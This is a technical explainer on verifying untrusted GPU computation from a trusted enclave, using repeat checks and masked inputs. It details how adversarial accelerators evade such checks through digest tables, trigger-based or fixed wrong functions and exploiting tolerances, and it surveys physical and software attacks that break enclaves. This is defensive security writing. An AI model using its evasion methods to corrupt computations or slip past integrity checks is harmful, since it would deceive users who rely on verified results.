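# Verifying untrusted GPU computation with repeated execution and masked inputs

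## The trusted enclave, the untrusted accelerator and the adversary between them

Verifiable outsourcing lets a machine that the user trusts hand work to a faster machine that the user does not trust, and detect wrong results. In machine learning, the trusted machine is often an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE). An enclave is an isolated, hardware-protected region of a processor whose code and data the rest of the computer cannot read or change. The faster machine is an accelerator, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), which does the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the work of running a neural network. The GPU typically belongs to someone else, such as a cloud company or a customer who runs a software firm's model on their own premises. That owner, or an intruder on the owner's system, could modify a result before the enclave receives it. The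 aim is to detect such modifications without making the enclave do the whole computation itself.

In the simplest method, the repeat check, the enclave sends the same computation again at a random later time and compares the two results. An accelerator that recognises the second request can defeat this check, so the enclave may first combine its inputs with secret random data, called a mask. Both methods rely on secrets, so their effectiveness depends on how well the enclave keeps them.

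### What an enclave protects, and what attestation proves

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects part of a single application from the operating system. Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP do the same for a whole virtual machine, which comprises a guest operating system and all its programs. Arm's TrustZone, common in phones, splits the processor into a normal and a secure world. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel will drop SGX in favour of TDX after that coming generation of server chips, and support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. Much of the research on offloading assumes SGX, but the checks would work with any of the four.

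A remote user needs evidence that they are communicating with an enclave. Attestation provides it, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. As the enclave starts, the hardware and software compute a hash (a short digest) of each layer of code before running it. The chip then signs a report containing those hashes and a number the user has just chosen, which prevents an old report from being reused. The user checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software they expect before sending any data.

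*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, points out that attestation proves which code the machine loaded but not whether that code is correct. It also doesn't prove where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden in which an attacker silently diverts a connection from the genuine server to a compromised one. Sardar's group tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none stopped the diversion. The user also has to trust the manufacturer's secrets and certificates, on which all the evidence depends.

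### Why large models run badly inside one

Memory was the first obstacle to running large models inside an enclave. SGX supported 512 MB of encrypted memory on client hardware and supports 1 TB on current servers, according to *Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). An 8-billion-parameter language model at two bytes per parameter needs 16 GB, about thirty times the smaller figure. TrustZone has no single limit, since the device maker decides how much memory to set aside for the secure world, but phones have little to spare. TDX and SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines and can hold large models, so memory is no longer the deciding factor on those systems.

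An enclave on a CPU can run a large model, but so slowly that few would pay for the result. To produce each token for a single user, an ordinary (dense) model must read essentially all its weights from memory. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested a server with 24 listed channels of DDR5-5200 memory, which could deliver at most about 1,000 GB per second to its two CPUs. One of the server's eight B300 GPUs, NVIDIA chips of the current Blackwell generation, moved 2,879 GB per second with its protected mode on. At that rate, the eight GPUs together read memory about 23 times as fast as the CPUs could. The gap in raw arithmetic is even wider when the machine serves many users at once.

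### One layer, from the enclave and back

A neural network is a chain of layers. A layer f is linear if f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) and f(ax) = a·f(x) for any inputs x and r and any number a. Multiplying by a fixed weight matrix is linear, and so is convolution, the basic operation of image models. Adding a constant afterwards makes the layer non-linear, but the enclave can do that addition itself with very little computation. Activation functions, which transform each number separately, are non-linear, and so are normalisation and softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that sum to one.

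One weight matrix W in Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns. The accelerator already holds W. The enclave holds the input x, which consists of 4,096 numbers, and sends it to the accelerator either plainly or under a mask. The accelerator is supposed to compute y = Wx, which takes 58.7 million multiplications, and return the resulting 14,336 numbers, but a dishonest accelerator returns y + δ instead, where δ is the modification. The enclave removes any mask, applies the non-linear step itself, and sends the result out as the input to the next matrix, so an undetected error carries into all later computations.

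The accelerator does about 3,200 multiplications for every number that passes between it and the enclave. This ratio makes offloading worthwhile, but the enclave would lose the entire saving if it recomputed Wx to check the result.

The division of labour suits the convolutional networks used for images better than transformers, the design behind today's language models. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Securing Transformer-based AI Execution via Unified TEE and Crypto-protected Accelerators* that linear layers account for more than 98% of the computation in convolutional networks. In transformers, the computation in the softmax grows with the square of the text's length, and the attention step multiplies two matrices that both depend on the input. This product is linear in either matrix only while the other stays fixed, so methods built for a constant W do not carry over directly.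 Xue and colleagues built TwinShield to deal with both problems. It moves roughly 87% of the computation to the GPU, and it runs 3.9 to 6.1 times faster than earlier schemes when it both hides the data and verifies the results.

Confidentiality and integrity are separate goals. Confidentiality means that the accelerator learns nothing about the inputs or the model, and integrity means that the enclave detects modified results. An accelerator could read everything and still answer correctly, or corrupt answers it cannot interpret. Existing systems often provide one without the other. According to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026), ShadowNet and SLIP mask the inputs to protect the model, while Soter sends them unmasked and adds hidden tests of whether the GPU computes correctly. The concern here is integrity, and masking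 helps because an adversary that cannot read its inputs has a harder time choosing modifications that will go undetected.

### What the adversary can do

Saini and colleagues give a precise threat model that suits the whole subject. They treat the enclave as a secure black box and assume the adversary controls everything outside it, including the operating system, the main memory and the accelerator. The adversary can read and change any message between the enclave and the accelerator. It knows the model's architecture and every detail of the protocol, so it may know how often the enclave checks on average. It also has the weights that the accelerator multiplies by, although some systems scramble these first. It does not know the enclave's secrets, which are the masks and the random choices of what to check and when.

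Simply refusing to answer falls outside the model. Nobody can force a hostile machine to work, and the enclave at least notices the silence.

The adversary need not own the hardware. *GPUBreach* (2026) used Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells, to take control of an NVIDIA GPU's memory tables. The attack could then tamper with machine-learning models and gain control of the host processor, although the paper showed the complete attack on only one GPU. Saini and colleagues mention attackers who want to damage a provider's reputation, and others who want to steer a model past a security filter without anyone noticing.

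Adversaries of this kind differ in how they use what they see. One may add errors blindly, without regard to the input, as a damaged memory cell would. A more careful adversary reads the inputs and corrupts an answer only when it recognises something worth corrupting. The hardest to catch also records the inputs it has met and what it did to each, and consults that record when a new request arrives. A 32-byte digest for each of a hundred million inputs takes 3.2 GB, a small fraction of one modern GPU's memory, so there is little reason to assume that a deliberate attacker would not keep such a record. A check that stops only blind errors may still be useful against faulty chips.

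### GPUs with a protected mode of their own

A more direct solution, available since 2023, is to extend the enclave to include the GPU. NVIDIA's H100 and its Blackwell successors can start in a confidential mode, attest to their own configuration, and exchange only encrypted data with a protected virtual machine. Trask and colleagues used an H100 enclave on Google's cloud to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, on questions that Google never saw.

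Yin and Wang (2026) measured the performance overhead of confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs, as did Asad and Grunseid (2026) in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

| What they measured | Protected mode off | Protected mode on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, B300 | 1,574 trillion operations/s | 1,570 trillion operations/s | Yin and Wang |
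| Copying data to the GPU, one process context, B300 | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s | Yin and Wang |
| Sending the GPU one command, B200 | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs | Asad and Grunseid |
| Serving language models, B300 | baseline | 13–27% slower | Yin and Wang |
| Serving language models, well-configured B200 | baseline | about 1–3% slower | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training on eight B200s | baseline | 10–13% slower | Asad and Grunseid |

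The two serving figures are closer than they look. Both studies find that arithmetic adds almost nothing to the loss, which comes from moving data and commands across the encrypted link. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 30 to 40% on standard software, which they attribute to avoidable settings, and Yin and Wang recovered 57% of one loss by changing a single scheduling option. These findings call for some caution because both pairs work for companies in the confidential-computing business. Many of Yin and Wang's numbers also come from single runs, and Asad and Grunseid measured how the protection affects performance but did not test whether it holds.

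For someone who rents such a server, configures it well and trusts both NVIDIA and the premises where it stands, the protected mode is probably the better choice, and checking results from outside adds little. Many people are not in that position. Xue and colleagues expect older GPUs without the feature, including the A100, to stay in data centres for years, and the GPUs that do have it need particular processors alongside them. Other accelerators are further behind. *SoK*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, surveys 51 designs for accelerator enclaves and finds that 43 work with only one type of device, that most require trust in a large body of software, and that few have reached real platforms. Yin and Wang found that even on the B300, when several GPUs share a network inside the server, the tenant cannot yet attest to the software that manages the network or to its routing tables.

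Software can also check that a GPU with no protected mode is running the right code. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) does this for the A100. An SGX enclave on the same machine sends the GPU a small program and a set of random challenges. The program uses the challenges to compute a checksum over its own code while keeping the GPU's processing units and registers as full as possible. This leaves no spare capacity for hidden instructions, so tampered code would give a wrong checksum or take measurably longer. If the correct checksum arrives in time, the enclave and the GPU agree on a key, and the program verifies and runs the real workload. The timing check works only if the enclave knows the GPU's exact model and clock speed and the program runs on the fastest GPU present. *SAGE* also assumes that the GPU's silicon, driver and runtime software can be trusted. Testing the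 returned numbers requires none of these assumptions, and it catches errors from a faulty chip as readily as those from a hostile driver.

### If the enclave breaks

Recent physical attacks have undermined the assumption that the enclave is a black box. In 2025 KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, an attack that uses a hardware module costing less than 50 euros to extract data from protected servers. In TEE.fail, published that October, Chuang and colleagues used equipment they built for under $1,000 to observe the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory. Current server enclaves encrypt deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and an observer can compile a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to data. The group used such a dictionary to recover the key behind Intel's attestation, which let them sign reports for machines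 with no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation with a report from another computer while running the workload unprotected.

The older SGX on client chips did not have this weakness because it did not encrypt deterministically. Chuang and colleagues attribute the change to the increase in memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a newer attack that uses a small board to drop chosen writes to memory, without reading memory at all. The processor then reads the old contents, which still decrypt correctly, and cannot detect that they are out of date. On TDX this was enough to forge attestation. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the board costs under $200 and that the effect on SEV-SNP is more limited.

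*TEE.fail* (2025) reports that Intel again called such physical attacks out of scope, and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that AMD plans no mitigation. *TEE Anchor* (2026) rightly notes that someone has to install these devices by hand, which is hard in a guarded data centre. But guards don't protect against the data centre's owner, and here the adversary may well own the machine. Other attacks need only software. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on SEV-SNP that needs no physical access and lets a malicious host read and change protected memory or forge attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) uses software to extract the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

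The damage to checks on an accelerator depends on what the attacker gains. An attacker who can read the enclave's memory learns which computations it will check and can corrupt the rest. They also learn the masks and any secret numbers used in a test, and can tailor a modification to them. Even without reading memory, an attacker could in principle do harm by dropping a write, which would leave an old mask in place for the enclave to use twice. An attacker who can write to the enclave or forge its attestation can simply report that the check passed. Extra checks don't fix this, because every check relies on the same secrets. Moving the enclave elsewhere may help. The arithmetic doesn't require it to be in the same machine as the GPU, so a modest server on the user's premises could do its job, though every input and result would have to travel over a slower link.

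## Repeating a computation at random times and comparing the results

The repeat check needs no special hardware in the accelerator, and it works for non-linear functions as well as linear ones. For a function f, such as multiplication by the Llama matrix W, and an input x, the enclave does the following:

1. Send x to the accelerator and receive a result y₁.
2. Store x and y₁, along with any settings that affect rounding, such as the number of requests processed together.
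3. Flip a secret coin that comes up heads with probability q, the checking rate. On tails, delete the record and move on.
4. On heads, choose a secret random delay and carry on with other work until it has passed.
5. Send x again, in the same form as before, and receive a second result y₂.
6. Compare y₁ with y₂, number by number. If no pair differs by more than the tolerance τ, accept y₁ and delete the record.
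7. Otherwise, stop trusting the accelerator, or compute f(x) inside the enclave to find out which result was wrong.

The records are small. For the Llama matrix, x and y₁ together contain 18,432 numbers, or about 37 KB at two bytes each, so a thousand pending checks need 37 MB. If the enclave requires exact equality, it can store a 32-byte hash of y₁ instead of y₁.

A mismatch doesn't reveal whether a faulty chip or an adversary caused it. Two systems that check neural network training respond strictly. *GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) has the enclave withhold its signature from the finished model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) stops the training and, where the hardware allows it, records the failure in protected storage so that the same enclave cannot certify a model later.

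Because of the delay, the enclave has to use y₁ before y₁ has been checked. This does little harm in training, where Ge and colleagues treat the model as provisional and release it only when every pending check has finished. A chatbot's answer may reach the user within seconds, so either the enclave holds the answer back until the check finishes, or an error may be detected only after the user has read the answer.

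### Why the schedule must be random and secret

If the enclave repeated every twentieth call, the adversary could answer those calls honestly and alter the rest. No check would fail, even though 95% of the results were wrong. *ERASMUS* (2017) addresses the same problem in unattended devices that regularly measure their own software, where malware can leave just before each measurement and return afterwards. It sets the time between measurements with a random number generator seeded with a secret key, and it prevents other software from reading the timer.

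The coin flips should also be independent of one another. If the enclave always checked exactly 100 of 1,000 calls, an adversary who recognised the repeats could count them and alter every result after the hundredth repeat. With independent flips, earlier checks give no information about later ones.

The order of steps 1 and 3 matters too. If the enclave flipped the coin before receiving y₁, the decision might leak, perhaps through a slight pause, and the adversary could answer honestly whenever a check was coming. Ge and colleagues therefore have the enclave flip it only after the GPU has submitted its result. When the repeat arrives, the adversary may realise that a check is under way, but it can no longer change y₁. It may also notice that the previous step gave the enclave extra work, but this doesn't help it predict the next flip. As a further precaution, Ge and colleagues suggest padding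 the enclave's response times or putting the checks in a queue that runs separately.

The random delay makes a repeat harder to recognise by putting other requests between it and the original. If the repeat came straight after the original, the adversary could easily recognise it and alter it in the same way. An adversary that keeps a record of past inputs can still find the match.

### What a single comparison can detect

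Let y be the correct result, and suppose for now that honest results agree exactly. The accelerator returns y + δ₁ the first time and y + δ₂ the second time, where either modification may be zero. The enclave subtracts one from the other:

(y + δ₁) − (y + δ₂) = δ₁ − δ₂

The correct result cancels out, so the comparison depends only on whether the two modifications differ.

| First result | Second result | Difference | Outcome |
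|---|---|---|---|
| y | y | 0 | Passes, correctly |
| y + δ | y | δ | Fails |
| y | y + δ | −δ | Fails, although the first result was correct |
| y + δ₁ | y + δ₂, with δ₂ ≠ δ₁ | δ₁ − δ₂ | Fails |
| y + δ | y + δ | 0 | **Passes, although both results are wrong** |

Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, found that two NVIDIA cards of the same model gave identical matrix products. When they flipped a single bit in one card's product, the relative difference rose from zero to 0.159. When they applied the same corruption, half the size of the output, to four identical copies, the copies still agreed exactly, so comparing them did not reveal the error.

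Identical errors can also arise without an adversary, for instance when a faulty GPU program makes the same mistake every time it runs. Alpay and Başaran injected such errors into an attention computation and into a scatter operation, which adds numbers to selected positions of an array. The difference between runs was exactly zero in both cases.

How often would a check catch an adversary who doesn't recognise repeats at all? Suppose the adversary alters each call independently with probability p, and always adds the same δ. The first result is wrong and the second right with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse has the same probability. If the adversary alters both results, which happens with probability p², the modifications cancel. The probability of a mismatch is therefore

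P(mismatch) = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

For a call that the enclave has chosen to check, the probability of a mismatch is 18% at p = 0.1. It reaches its maximum of 50% at p = 0.5, then falls to 18% at p = 0.9 and zero at p = 1. An adversary who adds the same δ to every result therefore always passes, even without reading any inputs. Over all calls, the probability that a given call leads to a mismatch is 2qp(1 − p).

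An adversary who picks a new δ each time does much worse. If no two modifications ever coincide, the results match only when both are unaltered, so the probability of a mismatch is 1 − (1 − p)², which rises steadily to 1 as the adversary alters results more often. If the adversary always uses the same δ, the probability of a mismatch falls once p exceeds one half.

### Where to run the repeat

Repeating the computation on the same accelerator takes the least extra work, because the enclave only has to send the input again. Honest results are also the most likely to match exactly, because the hardware and software are the same. But the adversary controls both answers, so a match doesn't prove that they are correct.

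A second accelerator helps if somebody else controls it, because the adversary would then have to corrupt both machines and coordinate the modifications. Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram (2021), in *DarKnight*, spread masked inputs over several GPUs and could detect wrong results even if all but one of the GPUs returned them. They assumed that only some of the GPUs would collude, and suggested renting them in different regions or from different cloud companies. This assumption is reasonable if an intruder has broken into a few servers, but not if the adversary owns the whole data centre, because two GPUs with the same owner are no more independent than one GPU used twice.

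Only a repeat inside the enclave gives a trusted answer. δ₂ is then zero, so the comparison shows δ₁ itself, regardless of whether the adversary is consistent or recognises inputs. An adversary who adds the same δ to every call fails every check, whereas a repeat on the accelerator would never catch it. The enclave also has the correct result, so it can continue without the accelerator if it has to.

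Repeating a call on the accelerator compares well with checking it inside the enclave when cheating is occasional and inconsistent. If the adversary alters 10% of calls at random, always by the same amount, the enclave check finds a mismatch 10% of the time and the accelerator repeat finds one 18% of the time, because either of the two runs may be altered. The enclave check finds more mismatches once the adversary alters more than half of calls. In half of the accelerator mismatches, however, the first result was correct.

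The survey *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (2022) lists rerunning all or part of the work in an enclave as one way to ensure integrity. Enclaves are slow, so in practice the systems rerun only part of it. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues trained image models 2 to 20 times faster this way than entirely inside SGX. Ge and colleagues fine-tuned language models with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. Their checks added 4.4 to 14.9% to the running time of ordinary GPU training, whereas training entirely in the enclave was 8 to 9.2 times slower.

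Another drawback is that the results are hard to compare, because a CPU and a GPU rarely produce exactly the same numbers, even when both run the computation correctly.

### Why honest results can differ

Computers store most real numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which numbers are added affects the result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates this with the numbers 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps only about two to three decimal digits. Working from left to right in BF16, 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 gives about 0.2002, the closest BF16 value to 0.2. But 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 gives about 0.2012, because the computer rounds the intermediate sum of 0.3.

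Each output of the Llama matrix is a sum of 4,096 products. A GPU computes parts of this sum in parallel and then combines them. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, traces the order of addition to two levels. The chip determines the lower level. On an A100, for example, one basic operation in BF16 adds eight products to a running total. At the higher level, the software divides the matrix in a way that depends on the matrix's shape, the number format and the library version. None of this is random, so the same setup should give the same bits every time.

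The exception is atomic addition, in which many groups of threads add to the same memory location in the order they finish. That order varies from run to run because it depends on factors such as memory delays and chip temperature.

Cankaya tested this on NVIDIA GPUs with two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without turning on any reproducibility settings. The tests used models from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek, and prompts that were typically 10,000 tokens long. When the setup stayed the same, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results, except with a few models that store their weights as small integers. Cankaya traced those exceptions to atomic additions in the code that converts the integers back. Switching to a different conversion program made one of the affected models, Qwen 3 8B, reproducible.

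Alpay and Başaran found the same pattern on newer Blackwell cards. Dense matrix products gave identical results over 24 repeats in all four number formats they tried, and so did attention and ordinary sums. Two operations that use atomic additions gave results that differed between runs by a few parts in 100,000.

A repeat can therefore match exactly, but only if the enclave keeps the right settings fixed. The table shows Cankaya's results from changing one thing at a time.

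| Change between the two runs | Effect on the bits |
|---|---|
| Another card of the same model | None |
| A different GPU model | Changes them |
| Different text in the other requests of the batch | None |
| A different number of requests in the batch | Usually changes them, with exceptions |
| Whole layers moved to other GPUs | None |
| Each layer split across a different number of GPUs | Changes them |
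| A different program for the attention step | Changes them |
| CUDA 12.8 replaced by 12.9 (NVIDIA's software platform), on an A100 | None |
| CUDA 11.8 replaced by 12.1, on an A100 | Changes internal values by 1–5% |

Batch size, the number of requests that the GPU processes together, is the setting most likely to make repeated results differ, because a busy server changes it constantly. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) both describe research that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published in September 2025. The company found that changes in batch size caused most of the variation in language models' answers when all deliberate randomness was turned off. Many users had blamed parallel processing on the GPU, but the individual GPU programs gave the same result for a fixed batch size.

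The effect of batch size also depends on the length of the text. A December 2025 post, *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI*, listed batch size as having no effect while a model processes its prompt. Cankaya's later measurements limit this to prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. While the model generates its answer, batch size usually changes the resulting bits, though neighbouring sizes such as four and five sometimes give the same ones.

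The enclave should therefore put a repeat into a batch of the same size as the original. It can fill the rest of the batch with new requests, since their content doesn't affect the result. Cankaya tested this only for the first request in a batch, so it is safer to keep the repeat in the same position too.

Software can also remove the dependence on batch size by always adding numbers in the same order. According to Cankaya, the version from Thinking Machines Lab reduces throughput by about 20%, while DeepSeek reports very little loss with the version it built for its V4 models. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, a set of programs for linear layers that gave identical bits on three GPU architectures for every matrix shape tested. With software like this, the enclave could compare results from two different kinds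 of accelerator exactly.

An enclave may also be able to compare the GPU's result exactly with its own. Cankaya wrote a program that runs entirely on a CPU and imitates every rounding step of the GPU. For one of the two main parts of a Qwen 3 4B layer, it exactly matched the A100, L40, L40S and H100. For the other part, attention, it matched all 71 million values at a length of 4,000 tokens. Cankaya designed the program for inspectors who check what a company's computers have been doing, but an enclave could in principle run it too. It would be slow, since Cankaya expects imitating the arithmetic to take at least ten times as much computation as doing it directly.

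These results cover running trained models on NVIDIA hardware. Training is less predictable because some programs that compute gradients use atomic additions, although deterministic alternatives exist.

### What a tolerance lets through

Where exact equality isn't possible, the enclave needs a tolerance τ greater than zero. It accepts two results if all corresponding numbers differ by at most τ. If rounding can make honest results differ by up to ε, the enclave must set τ to at least ε to avoid false alarms.

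An adversary can exploit the tolerance τ, which leaves room for rounding differences of up to ε. Even if the enclave computes the second result, a modification of at most τ − ε always passes, because modification and rounding together cannot exceed τ. With τ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the adversary can add 0.009 to every number in every result and never fail a check. A modification larger than τ + ε always fails, and whether one in between passes depends on the rounding. If the repeat runs on the accelerator, the limit applies only to the difference between the two modifications, so the adversary could add 5 to the first result and 5.009 to the second and still pass.

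When a language model gives two possible next words almost equal scores, an error well below τ may still change which one it outputs.

The size of the modification an adversary can hide depends on the number format. Alpay and Başaran used a different test of matrix products but calibrated it in the same way, setting τ at three times the largest error they saw in correct runs. On an H200 GPU, an adversary could hide a modification of 0.1% of the output in the 16-bit format FP16, and 0.5% in the 8-bit format FP8.

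Ge and colleagues found that a single tolerance worked badly for training. The GPU and the enclave usually agreed very closely, but on rare steps the difference could be ten times larger than normal even without tampering. A tolerance set for the usual steps would stop honest runs, while one set for the rare steps would let an adversary introduce large errors on any step without being detected.

Their solution is for the enclave to keep a running total of the small differences it finds when checking steps, and to stop the training if the total exceeds a limit. If a difference is unusually large, the enclave repeats the computation with higher precision. It rejects the result if it is still too far off, and otherwise counts the event towards a second limit. Honest runs stay well below both limits, but an adversary that keeps cheating just below the tolerance eventually exceeds one.

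With a checking rate of 10%, the calculated limit on what an adversary could slip into an entire GPT-2 training run, over thousands of steps, was 9.5 gradients of the largest size the training allows. An adversary had at most a 5% chance of exceeding that limit and still passing. This limits the size of the hidden changes but not the harm they do, which depends on their direction and on when in the training they occur.

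## How copied modifications pass the comparison

If both results contain the same modification, it cancels out when they are compared, however large it is. The repeat check therefore tests only whether the two results agree, not whether they are correct.

An adversary can produce copied modifications in two ways. It can recognise a repeated input and give the same altered answer as before, or it can compute the same wrong function every time, which does not require knowing which requests are repeats.

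### Recognising the input and copying the earlier answer

Suppose the enclave sends its inputs without masks. The adversary keeps a table and handles each request x as follows:

1. Compute a short digest of x and look it up in the table.
2. If the digest is missing, compute f(x), choose any modification δ, store f(x) + δ under the digest, and return it.
3. If the digest is there, return the stored result.

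Answering the repeat takes the adversary almost no work, because the accelerator skips the multiplication. Storage is a bigger burden, since one result from the Llama matrix takes 28.7 KB and a million take 28.7 GB. The adversary can avoid most of this by storing only a digest and a short seed that regenerates δ, and computing f(x) again when the repeat arrives. It can also delete any entry older than the longest delay the enclave uses.

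Recomputing also helps the adversary when f uses atomic additions. Honest repeats of such operations differ slightly because of rounding, so an enclave might flag two results that match to the last bit. An adversary that recomputes f(x) and adds the old δ reproduces the normal rounding differences.

An adversary's best response to an input it recognises depends on what the checker compares that response with. *SERENE* (Esmaeili and Mtibaa, 2024) studies servers that process tasks for self-driving cars. The client gives each task to several servers and takes a majority vote. The dishonest servers also keep a list of past tasks, but when a task comes back, they assume it is a check and answer it correctly. Under a repeat check, a correct answer would expose the adversary, because the enclave compares it with the altered answer it already has.

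### Computing the same wrong function every time

The adversary needs no table if it replaces f with some fixed wrong function g. A fixed function gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so the repeat matches automatically. The previous section's example of adding one constant δ to every result is the simplest case, but g can be much more selective:

- **Changed weights.** The accelerator computes (W + E)x instead of Wx, where E is a fixed change to the weight matrix. The error, Ex, is different for each input.
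- **A trigger.** The accelerator returns f(x) + δ if x contains a certain pattern, and f(x) otherwise. Almost all results are correct.
- **Cheaper arithmetic.** The accelerator rounds the weights to four bits to save memory traffic. The owner may simply want to cut costs.
- **Errors that look random.** The accelerator adds noise that it generates from x and a secret key. Each input gets its own error, but the same input always gets the same one.

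Without a table, the adversary's changes can depend only on the input and on secrets that stay fixed. If it switches from one wrong function to another, any repeat whose original came before the switch may fail the comparison. An adversary with a table can choose each modification during the original run, for any reason, and copy it later.

### Why a higher checking rate doesn't help

Let m be the probability that a checked call produces a mismatch. The enclave checks each call independently with probability q, so if the calls are also independent of one another, over n calls

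P(at least one mismatch) = 1 − (1 − qm)ⁿ.

The second result y₂ equals the first result y₁ whether the adversary returns y₁ from a stored table or computes both results with the same fixed function g(x). The difference y₁ − y₂ is therefore 0, which passes an exact comparison and any tolerance τ. So m = 0, and the probability of a mismatch is 1 − 1ⁿ = 0 for every q and n.

Raising the checking rate from 5% to 100% increases the accelerator's work from 1.05 computations per call to 2 but still detects neither adversary. Sending the input ten times instead of twice doesn't help either, since the enclave receives ten copies of g(x). By contrast, an adversary that ignores repeats and adds the same δ to a random 10% of calls has m = 0.18. Over 100 calls, it fails at least one check with probability 60% at q = 5%, and almost certainly at q = 100%.

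Other checks that compare an accelerator's output only with its own output have a similar weakness. *CheckNet* (Comiter, Teerapittayanon and Kung, 2019) trained image classifiers to give their answer several times, through secret, overlapping sets of output values that should all agree. An untrusted device could pass this first test by returning an old, genuine answer to a different image, because that answer's values agreed with one another. Only a second test, which compared a short code computed from the image with one computed from the output, could detect the substitution. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, CheckNet scored 0.87 and 0.88 against old answers on two small models, and 0.98 and 0.99 against random ones. The second test also misses small changes to the output.

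### What else can reveal a repeat

A mask can hide the input completely, as a one-time pad does, but the adversary still sees when each request arrives, how large it is and which matrix it is for. The adversary can use these details to link a repeat to its original even when the contents look unrelated.

| What the adversary sees | How it can reveal a repeat | What the enclave should do |
|---|---|---|
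| Time of arrival | Repeats come after a fixed delay, or when the enclave would otherwise be idle | Send everything in regular time slots and fill empty slots with dummy requests |
| Place in the batch | Repeats always take the last place | Give originals random places, and put each repeat in its original's place |
| Message size | The text has an unusual length | Pad originals and repeats to a few standard lengths |
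| Order of requests | A normal request continues from layer 12 to layer 13, but the repeat stops at layer 12 | Send the repeat through all the layers |
| Labels and memory addresses | The repeat reuses the original's request number or buffer | Assign new ones every time |

The adversary can match a masked repeat to its original by message size if only one recent request had that length. For a text of 1,317 tokens, the input to the Llama matrix contains 1,317 × 4,096 numbers, or 10.8 MB at two bytes each, and a mask doesn't change this. Padding the text to 2,048 tokens hides the length but adds 56% to a linear layer's computation, while padding to the next multiple of 256 adds 17% and hides less. The enclave has to pad the original too, because a repeat with a different shape might round differently.

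To copy a modification, the adversary needs to know which earlier request is being repeated, not just that the request is a repeat. If 200 earlier requests look the same from outside and each received a different δ, a guess has a 1 in 200 chance of being right. But an adversary who gave all 200 the same δ can reuse it without guessing.

### Sending the repeat to a second accelerator

A second accelerator helps only if somebody else controls it, and separate owners can still collude. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017) warns that a client who gives the same task to two clouds may accept a wrong result if the clouds coordinate, and proposes smart contracts to counter this. Esmaeili and Mtibaa object that rewarding servers for betraying their partners can't guarantee that they won't collude. Such rewards also don't help when one owner controls both accelerators, because that owner has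 no partner to betray.

The two accelerators can compute the same g without communicating while they work, so cutting the connection between them doesn't prevent it. Their owners may have agreed on g in advance, or honest owners may both have installed the same tampered software library.

Alpay and Başaran compared a corrupted product from one device with the correct product from another and found a relative difference of 1.43, which is easy to detect. But four identically corrupted copies agreed with each other, so they conclude that redundancy protects against accidental faults and adversaries who don't coordinate, but not against one who corrupts every copy alike. Their corruption also passed a separate test of the matrix product, because they designed it using the test's random numbers, which were already public.

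More accelerators help if some of them are honest. In *SERENE*, the client saves some old tasks with their results and later sends those tasks only to servers that have never seen them. If at least two servers then agree on an answer that differs from the earlier majority, the client concludes that some servers are colluding and starts a longer procedure to identify them. Esmaeili and Mtibaa report that this works in simulations even when 90% of the servers collude, but they assume at least two honest ones. An enclave with a single accelerator cannot use this method because it has no other server to send the old tasks to.

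*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) needs only one honest provider to get the correct result. The client gives the same program to several providers and compares hashes of their results. If two hashes differ, a referee with little computing power finds the first training step where the providers diverged, then the first operation within that step where they did. It recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. An enclave would make a good referee. Honest providers' results have to match bit for bit, so Arun and colleagues wrote operations that add numbers in the same order on any GPU. These operations slowed large matrix multiplications by less than 30% and added about 60% to the running time of a small Llama model.

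The procedure looks for a dishonest provider only when the hashes differ. If they match, it reports no dispute and stops, so providers who all compute the same g pass. If every provider is dishonest but their answers differ, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the remaining provider's wrong result.

### Running different implementations

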